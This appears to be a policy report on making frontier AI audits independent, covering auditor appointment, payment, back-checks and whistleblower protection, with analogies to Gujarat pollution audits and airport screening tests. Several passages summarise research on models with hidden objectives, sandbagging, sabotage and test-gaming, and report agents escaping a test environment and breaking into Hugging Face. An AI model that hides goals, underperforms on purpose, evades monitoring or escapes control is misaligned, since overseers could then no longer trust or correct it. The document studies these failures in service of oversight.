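The board's leadership approved random assignment, set fees and repeat measurements in 2012. Because a court had ordered the audits, it also had to agree to the changes. Only random assignment and set fees took effect, in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the board's officials decide who audits which plant. As of 2019, the repeat measurements had not begun, and officials were still checking the reports themselves. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspects that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, kept the board from adopting the rest.

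Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) summarises a board order showing that random assignment was still in use that year. Without back-checks, however, the board cannot measure how truthful the auditors are or pay them for accuracy. The experiment also gives no estimate of how well half the package works without the other half.

The reform spread slowly. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied it but made no changes, partly because those states had no auditors and a new rule could have faced a legal challenge. In August 2025 the national government issued audit rules that provide for random assignment and bar auditors from projects in which they have financial, family or consulting ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment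 Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators. At the end of December 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency to run the system.

### Access as payment in AI auditing

A frontier developer can influence evaluators even without paying them, because they need access to its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal for making AI auditors independent, notes that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and negotiate the terms one contract at a time. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not get to test its next model. The paper therefore recommends that payment never depend on an audit's results, but considers this rule insufficient while evaluators still hope for future work or access. METR has the right to publish without Anthropic's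 approval, but it still hopes for future work or access.

Further promises from the companies would not end this dependence. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company would bring in outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the plan. Each company would choose its own reviewers.

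Reputation gives auditors a reason to be honest, because a report is of little use if nobody believes it, but it may not be enough without reform. Duflo and colleagues found some sign of this incentive in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more, yet false reports still dominated the market. They add that in the United States, even markets with a few large, well-known auditors have not reliably produced honest reports without regulation.

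Any replacement has to settle who appoints the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work. The table compares the arrangements in Gujarat with usual practice in frontier AI.

| Decision | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Gujarat since 2015 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The plant | Researchers, at random | Software, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat rate | The plant, at a set fee | Philanthropists and developers |
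| Who checks the auditor | The board, rarely | Engineering colleges, on site | Board officials, on paper | No dedicated body |

### Who appoints the auditor

Random assignment suits a market with many auditors and many clients. The Gujarat experiment had 42 similarly qualified audit firms in its first year. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and its evaluators specialise. Apollo Research, for example, tests mainly for deception, and SecureBio for biological risks. A public body could instead keep a list of qualified teams and appoint one for several years. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but could not choose the team. Duflo and colleagues also suggest terms longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they would at an AI company.

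Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers requires a law, or at least a contract they cannot easily leave. Standard contracts would be a modest start. Brundage and colleagues favour them because a company that can bargain over access and publication can also shop for the evaluator who accepts the weakest terms. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to undergo independent evaluation, though only if they can find qualified evaluators. US law may move in the opposite direction, since Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring independent evaluations.

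A public body that appoints auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Gujarat's government wanted industrial growth, and a national government may want its AI companies to outcompete foreign ones. Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments share the power to appoint and remove the board of any body that oversees AI auditors. They also propose that many board members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

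### Who pays

Brundage and colleagues listed several alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, but did not recommend one. They wanted research on these alternatives to begin urgently and make progress by the end of 2026.

Insurers are good candidates to pay for audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they care most about losses they expect to cover, and Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to help mainly with the risks of using AI. It would help less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Business customers could also pay, but they have more reason to ask whether a model works for them than whether it endangers others.

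Paying auditors from a pool run by a regulator, or from a levy on the whole industry, comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Each developer would have to pay regardless of what its audit found, and could not withhold money from an auditor it disliked. The levy need not be large. A rate of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of industry revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than the £66 million that the British government's AI Security Institute receives.

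Evidence from credit ratings also suggests that who pays matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

If developers keep paying auditors directly, a cap on each client's share of an auditor's income can limit how much the auditor depends on any one of them. Other industries typically set the cap at 10 or 15 per cent. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15 per cent, and there may not be that many. If there aren't, the auditor would have to take other work or accept a higher cap. Consulting for the same developers would only make the auditor more dependent on them, which is why Brundage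 and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing a company and advising it.

### Who checks the auditor

Back-checks are harder to arrange in AI than in Gujarat, where a college could send someone to take another water sample. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with equal access could repeat an audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting fraud at Enron. The new body would set standards and inspect auditors' work, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could also define how much assurance each kind of audit provides, and they sketch four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

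The share of audits that an inspector should repeat depends on how many each auditor does. Suppose the inspector repeats a random 20 per cent. An auditor who falsifies ten audits then has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them repeated. With two false audits, the chance is 36 per cent. Since an AI evaluator may complete only a few deep audits a year, an inspector would have to repeat most of them to deter cheating as strongly. Repeating some of the tests from every audit would take less work and could still deter cheating, provided that the auditor cannot predict which tests will be repeated.

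### A small pool of experts with shares in the companies

Appointment and payment rules do not remove every conflict, because many people who understand frontier AI have worked for the developers and own shares in them. An evaluator with $2 million of stock in a company loses $60,000 if a critical report lowers the share price by 3 per cent, whoever pays the evaluator's salary. Excluding all shareholders might leave too few experts. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI. They propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose any they own. They leave open how to treat indirect holdings, such as shares held through a fund.

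Brundage and colleagues also favour cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes one such move, to METR. Someone with that background knows where a company's problems are likely to be, but may have to judge the work of former colleagues. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties. The lead auditor could end up leading in name only, so it might help to require lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

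Anthropic's recent stock market flotation made many of its employees millionaires, and some billionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Brundage and colleagues had worried that former employees of private companies could not sell their shares at short notice, but the flotation created a market for Anthropic's shares. Once former Anthropic employees are free to sell, an auditing body can reasonably require them to sell their shares before they lead an audit of the company.

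On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published an open letter urging safety-minded staff to leave frontier developers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also admits that he played down the dangers for years to keep doing work he loved. No client was paying him to play them down, and disclosing his shareholdings would not have revealed the bias.

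Bengio acknowledges that staff who stay have far more information and resources than the public, which is the main objection to his advice to leave from the standpoint of oversight. If the most worried staff leave, less worried people may replace them. Leaving improves oversight only if those who go find jobs where they still have enough access and people listen to them. Auditors with guaranteed access offer such jobs, but few of these auditors exist. Bengio also has a stake in this because he wants recruits for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Staff who move there may do useful research, but they do not add to the number of auditors.

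### Signs that an audit system is failing

In Gujarat, the clearest sign of false reporting was that results bunched just inside the limit. Auditors under the old system placed 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit for particulates, but back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. The back-checks ruled out innocent explanations for the bunching, such as plants spending just enough to comply or the regulator setting a limit that most plants could only just meet.

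AI developers also set thresholds, such as a level of dangerous capability that triggers stricter safeguards. If one model after another scores just below a threshold, an oversight body should have someone else repeat the tests. But often there is no numerical threshold to compare scores with. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers tend to set the level of unacceptable risk very high in their safety policies and to make vague claims about how well safeguards work. When a limit is undefined, auditors can approve almost anything without misreporting a result.

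An audit's price is easier to check. When the fee is lower than the cost of the necessary tests, as it was in Gujarat, the auditor is probably skipping tests. An oversight body can estimate how many expert hours an audit requires and compare that with the hours the contract pays for.

In each year of the experiment, about three plants in ten filed no report, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that the plants that were dirtiest under the old system were especially likely to stay out. Among AI developers, Brundage and colleagues describe Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside evaluators. An oversight body that counts only completed audits may therefore miss the developers that most need one.

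## Commissioning audits that try to find failures

An auditor with no reason to be lenient can still miss a dangerous flaw if the audit only checks compliance with a written standard. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* examines one such audit, in which an outside party assesses whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework. An adversarial auditor instead assumes there is a flaw and tries to trigger a failure.

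An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. Each developer writes its own framework for catastrophic risks, so one with a weak framework could pass this compliance check. Such checks catch skipped procedures, which are easy to prove to a regulator, but may overlook dangers that no procedure mentions.

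### Finding more with the same auditors

Adversarial audits can find more faults with the same auditors by giving them deeper access, more time and a reward for finding faults. The best measurements of detection come from auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in an AI model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. These games use seeded faults to test a whole investigation.

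*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the goal. Three of the teams found it.

Four teams are too few to measure what helped, and people cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts would find the goal about as often (1 − 0.87⁴ = 43 per cent) if someone could pick out the right answer. The most useful tools examined the model's internal workings and searched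 its training data, neither of which is available to an outsider who can only send the model questions. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may overstate their ability.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *AuditBench* by keeping the investigator the same and changing its tools. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, a small AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each. It identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation, and up to 58 per cent of the time when a second model supplied it with a wide variety of prompts.

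Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and it largely disappeared for models that had learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confession. Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped less than varied prompts, and one tool, which steered models towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The investigator sometimes had useful evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis, a limit of ability that more access does not remove.

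An audit's success also depends on what the auditors choose to read. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work without concealing it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was lost among so many transcripts. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. That researcher does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, so someone with less practice might have done worse.

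Real investigations can involve far more material. Semafor reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found about 1,300 transcripts, together about as long as 10,000 novels. They could not read them all, so METR had AI analyse them, using $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. An evaluator that needs a company's credits to analyse the evidence depends on that company in one more way.

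In a test whose results appeared in October 2026, one researcher from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found gaps, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to most settings where it deploys frontier models.

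An auditor who earns a bonus for every alleged fault will allege too many. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute with rules that guarded against this. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, for example by failing a test on purpose. The auditors received two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. To win, they had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50 per cent confident that each harmless model was, and a referee had to find their evidence clear. A buyer could write a similar rule into an audit contract, with a bonus for each fault that a referee confirms and a deduction for each false alarm.

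### How much a clean result is worth

When an audit finds nothing, the buyer needs to know how thoroughly the auditor was able to look for problems. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues are meant to indicate this. The cost estimates for the levels are very uncertain, and the dates given for them are forecasts made in January 2026.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor can still miss | Cost | Feasible |
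|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through its interface; a few internal documents and interviews | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Long-running concealment; problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
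| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. At the end of 2026, AAL-1 is clearly feasible. AAL-2 is probably feasible wherever a developer cooperates as closely as Anthropic now does with METR. AAL-3 is still not feasible, for institutional as well as technical reasons. It requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. It also requires an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself, and frontier AI has no such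 body.

For $1 million, a buyer could commission about two AAL-1 audits or, at the lowest estimate, one AAL-2 audit. The AAL-2 audit is usually the better choice if the buyer worries that a company is not following its own policies, because AAL-1 auditors largely accept the company's statements. AAL-2 auditors gather most of the evidence themselves, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A developer that hid a bad test result, as Boeing did with its simulator trial, could deceive auditors at either level.

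### Covert tests at US airports

Even an audit that finds serious failures may not lead anyone to fix them. Inspectors from the US Department of Homeland Security pose as passengers and try to carry mock weapons and explosives through Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints. In 2015, ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an inspector set off an alarm, and screeners patted him down but missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

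That figure came from officials who had heard the results, and no public report confirms it. The department's inspector general, Roth (2015), told a U.S. House committee that the results were secret. But according to the hearing record, Roth said the failures involved technology, procedures and human error, with "layers of security simply missing".

The Secretary of Homeland Security ordered major changes, and TSA opened a training academy. Two years later, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) retested the checkpoints and again found weaknesses in equipment, procedures and screeners' performance. It made eight recommendations and, as before, kept the detailed results secret. When ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate was 80 per cent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark", according to Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport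 Security Tests* (2017). If both press figures are right, screeners went from passing about one test in 20 to about one in five, though the two rounds may have differed in difficulty.

TSA had received earlier warnings. The same House record mentions a leaked failure rate of 75 per cent that USA Today reported in 2007, and Roth (2016) counted eight covert audits since 2004. Roth told the Senate in 2015 that he hoped TSA's days of "simply ignoring the findings" were ending. Neglect may not fully explain the failures, because spotting rare threats in a long queue is hard even for an agency that is trying to improve. Either way, the inspectors were independent, adversarial and unannounced, and after more than a decade of their reports the checkpoints still failed most of the tests.

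### Scope, access, surprise, publication and response

Whoever commissions an audit should set its terms before it begins. Developers currently set most of them because they "have all the bargaining power", as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put it in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

A narrow scope suits a buyer with one specific fear, such as a model helping with biological weapons. But a model can cause harm inside the company before its release, so an audit of released products alone misses that risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope if they find something unexpected, and to choose their own measures of success. The scope must also fit the time available. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, narrowed its assessment and then got four days. AEF-1, a standard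 that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Auditors need access to a version of the model without its safeguards to see what could happen if the safeguards failed. They also need incident records and interviews with staff who know how the company makes decisions in practice. Developers worry that outsiders will take secrets to competitors. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times. Similar terms could make other developers more willing to grant this kind of access.

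Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A contract could instead give auditors the advantage of surprise by letting them choose some of the testing dates and withhold them from the company.

Surprising the model is harder because it may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Unexpectedly, the change can be for the worse. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that were especially prone to game their tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But tests that seem realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so auditors have to keep renewing them.

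METR and Redwood accepted restrictive publication terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a weakness can help an attacker. But secrecy also made it hard for the public to judge whether airport screening had improved. A sensible compromise would be to publish how many faults the auditor found, how serious they were and which remain unresolved, without the technical details. The Illinois law will require developers to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving an audit.

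The audit contract should name an executive who must answer each finding by a set date, because a deadline for publishing the report does not oblige anyone to fix the faults it describes. It should also require overdue findings to go to the board or a regulator. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office can impose deadlines for answering findings, but a private funder has to negotiate them before the audit starts.

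The buyer should also reserve part of the budget for a retest. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. The company did test its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is a good sign, but the designers already knew what the attack looked like. An outside retest could include variations they had not seen.

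### Faults that no auditor recognises

Auditors cannot report a fault they don't recognise, whatever their contract requires. In the sandbagging game, the auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly, fewer than random guessing would be expected to get right. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they declared fit for release was a sandbagger. When Taylor and colleagues then allowed them to train the models and gave them another 80 person-hours, they got two right.

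The auditors failed partly because they were short of time. They didn't run a test that later analysis suggests would probably have exposed the sandbagger they missed. Even with that test, some harmless models would have looked suspicious. The game may also have been harder than many real audits, because the opposing team deliberately trained the models to deceive, as a malicious developer might.

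Auditing games cannot measure how many faults lie beyond auditors' understanding, because people plant only faults they can imagine. A team that finds every planted fault may still miss others. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in the best current AI safety methods could survive even an AAL-3 audit.

Researchers disagree about how serious this already is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research sees strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not doing so to serve a very long-term goal. Selsam worries that such evidence will become harder to get as models improve.

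A buyer can somewhat reduce the risk of missing a fault by hiring teams that use different methods, since they are less likely to miss the same ones. Requiring the company to keep full records of training and use also helps. Auditors with better methods can then re-examine an old model and may find a fault that earlier auditors missed, if it has not already caused a disaster.

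## Protecting and rewarding insiders who report dangers

Employees may already know of faults that an outside auditor would miss. They work with a model for months, see unpublished test results, and hear why a launch date could not be moved. The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more of them (17 per cent) than auditors (10 per cent) or the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent).

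Noticing a danger is only the first step in oversight. Whether an employee then reports it truthfully depends largely on what they would lose by doing so.

### What keeps insiders quiet

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Outsiders could not have distinguished a former employee who signed and kept the promise from one who had no complaints.

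Equity also discourages current employees from reporting dangers, because they receive it on a schedule and can sell it only at certain times. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. An engineer who leaves early may therefore forfeit roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Many foreign staff also risk losing visas that depend on the employer's sponsorship.

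Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up his equity two months before any of it would have vested, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. His resignation post warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and drew more than 115 million views within days. A few weeks later, David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that the company's habit of releasing systems and then fixing them makes periodic failures inevitable, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

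Some people criticise their company and stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. He was dismissed about three weeks later, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, which quotes his post.

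According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says that Korbak and two colleagues mishandled sensitive information, while Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Whichever account is right, the episode suggests that reporting a particular danger is riskier for employees than voicing a general fear of AI, which they can often do without revealing anything confidential. A useful report of a particular danger usually depends on confidential information, and handling that information gives an employer grounds to dismiss them, whether or not that is the real reason.

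The law does little to protect insiders who report AI dangers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A company could release a model that its staff consider dangerous without breaking any law.

### Two legal tests of danger

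U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close this gap nationwide. The bill would bar employers from punishing staff for reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. US law has used almost the same wording for federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe to be imminent before an employee may speak.

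The bill, however, requires the employee to reasonably believe both that a danger exists and that the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the second condition, because a company could cite almost any response, however feeble, to argue that the employee had no protection. The reasonable-belief standard reduces this problem, since the employee need not turn out to be right. But a junior employee may not know how managers have responded, and so may not know whether a report would qualify for protection.

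California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a much higher threshold. An employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" only if it results from a catastrophic risk. According to the definitions on FindLaw, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

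Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report such dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this definition could cover anyone who works on information security or just a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although frontier developers often rely on them to attack and test models. The legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

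| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Not passed | In force |
| Who may report a danger | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Covered employees |
| Which dangers count | Substantial and specific, without an appropriate response from the company | Specific and substantial, resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Who may receive the report | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with power to act |
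| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required of developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages | Damages, legal fees, court orders against retaliation during the case |

The attack on Hugging Face shows how the two tests differ. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed beforehand that agents could break out of their test environment. The federal bill would have let the engineer report the flaw as a danger if managers were ignoring it. SB 53 would have required the engineer to belong to the covered group and have reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The tests differ even more when a model carries out a huge cyberattack on a person's orders, because SB 53 does not count such an attack as a catastrophic risk.

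SB 53 helps staff expose a company that breaks its own promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee, even one not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower protections, can report a breach of those duties to the authorities under California's older whistleblower law. An employee who could not prove a catastrophic risk might still show that the company had skipped a test its framework requires.

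Neither law would have been much help to the people whose cases made the news. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, but both laws protect only reports to authorities or to people inside the company. METR is not an authority, so disclosing something to it would not in itself earn an employee protection under either law. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that competition would make it cut corners later. His warning would probably not be specific enough for either test.

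### The law at the end of 2026

Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by early December 2026. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members were pressing to add export controls to that bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so its contents still seemed open. If neither route succeeds before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but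 the whistleblower bill has sponsors from both parties.

New York's original frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, had a section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, does not, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The loss is limited because New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of danger where nobody has broken a law, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. An AI researcher may therefore have broader protection there than in California.

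The Illinois law that will require independent audits also includes whistleblower rules. These protect covered employees, require internal reporting processes and forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that a company has violated the act, according to BillTrack50's summary. The whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audit requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

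### Whether protection and rewards work

US health care allows a rare comparison of the same kind of fraud with and without rewards for informants. The government pays for much of the country's health care, so a company that overcharges often defrauds the government. Under the False Claims Act, an informant can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care but only 14 per cent in other industries, where such rewards were seldom available.

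The comparison is observational, and health care differs from other industries in ways besides its rewards, such as perhaps leaving clearer billing records. The percentages also cover only frauds that came to light, so they can't be used to estimate how many stayed hidden. Even so, a difference of almost three to one is hard to explain if money doesn't influence people who know about a fraud.

The same study shows that informants had little protection in practice. Of the employees identified by name, 82 per cent alleged that they lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly because they spoke up.

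Rewards may also deter wrongdoing, because a company that expects its staff to report it has less reason to take the risk. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act promised informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in large securities cases. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to the risk that employees would report fraud for a reward with companies that already faced a similar risk under state laws. They estimated that the new rewards made accounting fraud 12 to 22 per cent less likely.

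Both studies concern fraud, which is illegal and usually leaves financial evidence. AI staff more often have to report dangers whose size is disputed. Rewards would probably increase reporting in AI too, but the effect could be much larger or smaller. The evidence for protection without rewards is weaker. Gitau and colleagues note that the US Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

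### Protection or bounty

A simple model helps in choosing between them. Let p be the chance of retaliation, L what the insider would lose, and C what the law would pay back on average. Let q be the chance of a reward, R its size, and m the value in money that the insider places on giving the warning. The insider gains by reporting if:

m + q × R > p × (L − C)

Legal protection raises the compensation an insider receives after retaliation (C) and may lower the chance of retaliation (p), while a bounty adds an expected gain equal to the chance of receiving it times its size (q × R). Suppose an engineer has a 50 per cent chance of facing retaliation and would lose $2 million if it happened. If the law restores 30 per cent of that loss, the engineer's expected loss is 0.5 × ($2 million − $600,000), or $700,000. If the law restored everything, including equity, the expected financial loss would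 be zero.

A bounty paid as a share of penalties works only if the penalties are large. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, so an informant guaranteed 30 per cent would receive at most $300,000 per violation, less than half of the engineer's expected loss. If a danger breaks no law, there is no penalty to share. A legislator with limited political capital should therefore first try to make the law restore lost equity. The federal bill provides double back pay but does not mention equity, and courts disagree on whether back pay includes unvested shares. Bounties become useful if penalties are high or a fixed public fund pays them.

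Insiders can already get rewards in some cases, though the federal bill would add none. Anthropic is now a listed company, so an employee who showed that it had misled investors about a model's dangers might qualify for an SEC reward. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of listed companies, but only if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

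### Internal or external channel

An internal report can reach someone who understands the system and can fix it the same day. SB 53 requires large developers to accept anonymous reports from covered employees, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses (text on FindLaw). Quarterly sharing gives boards information that management might otherwise filter.

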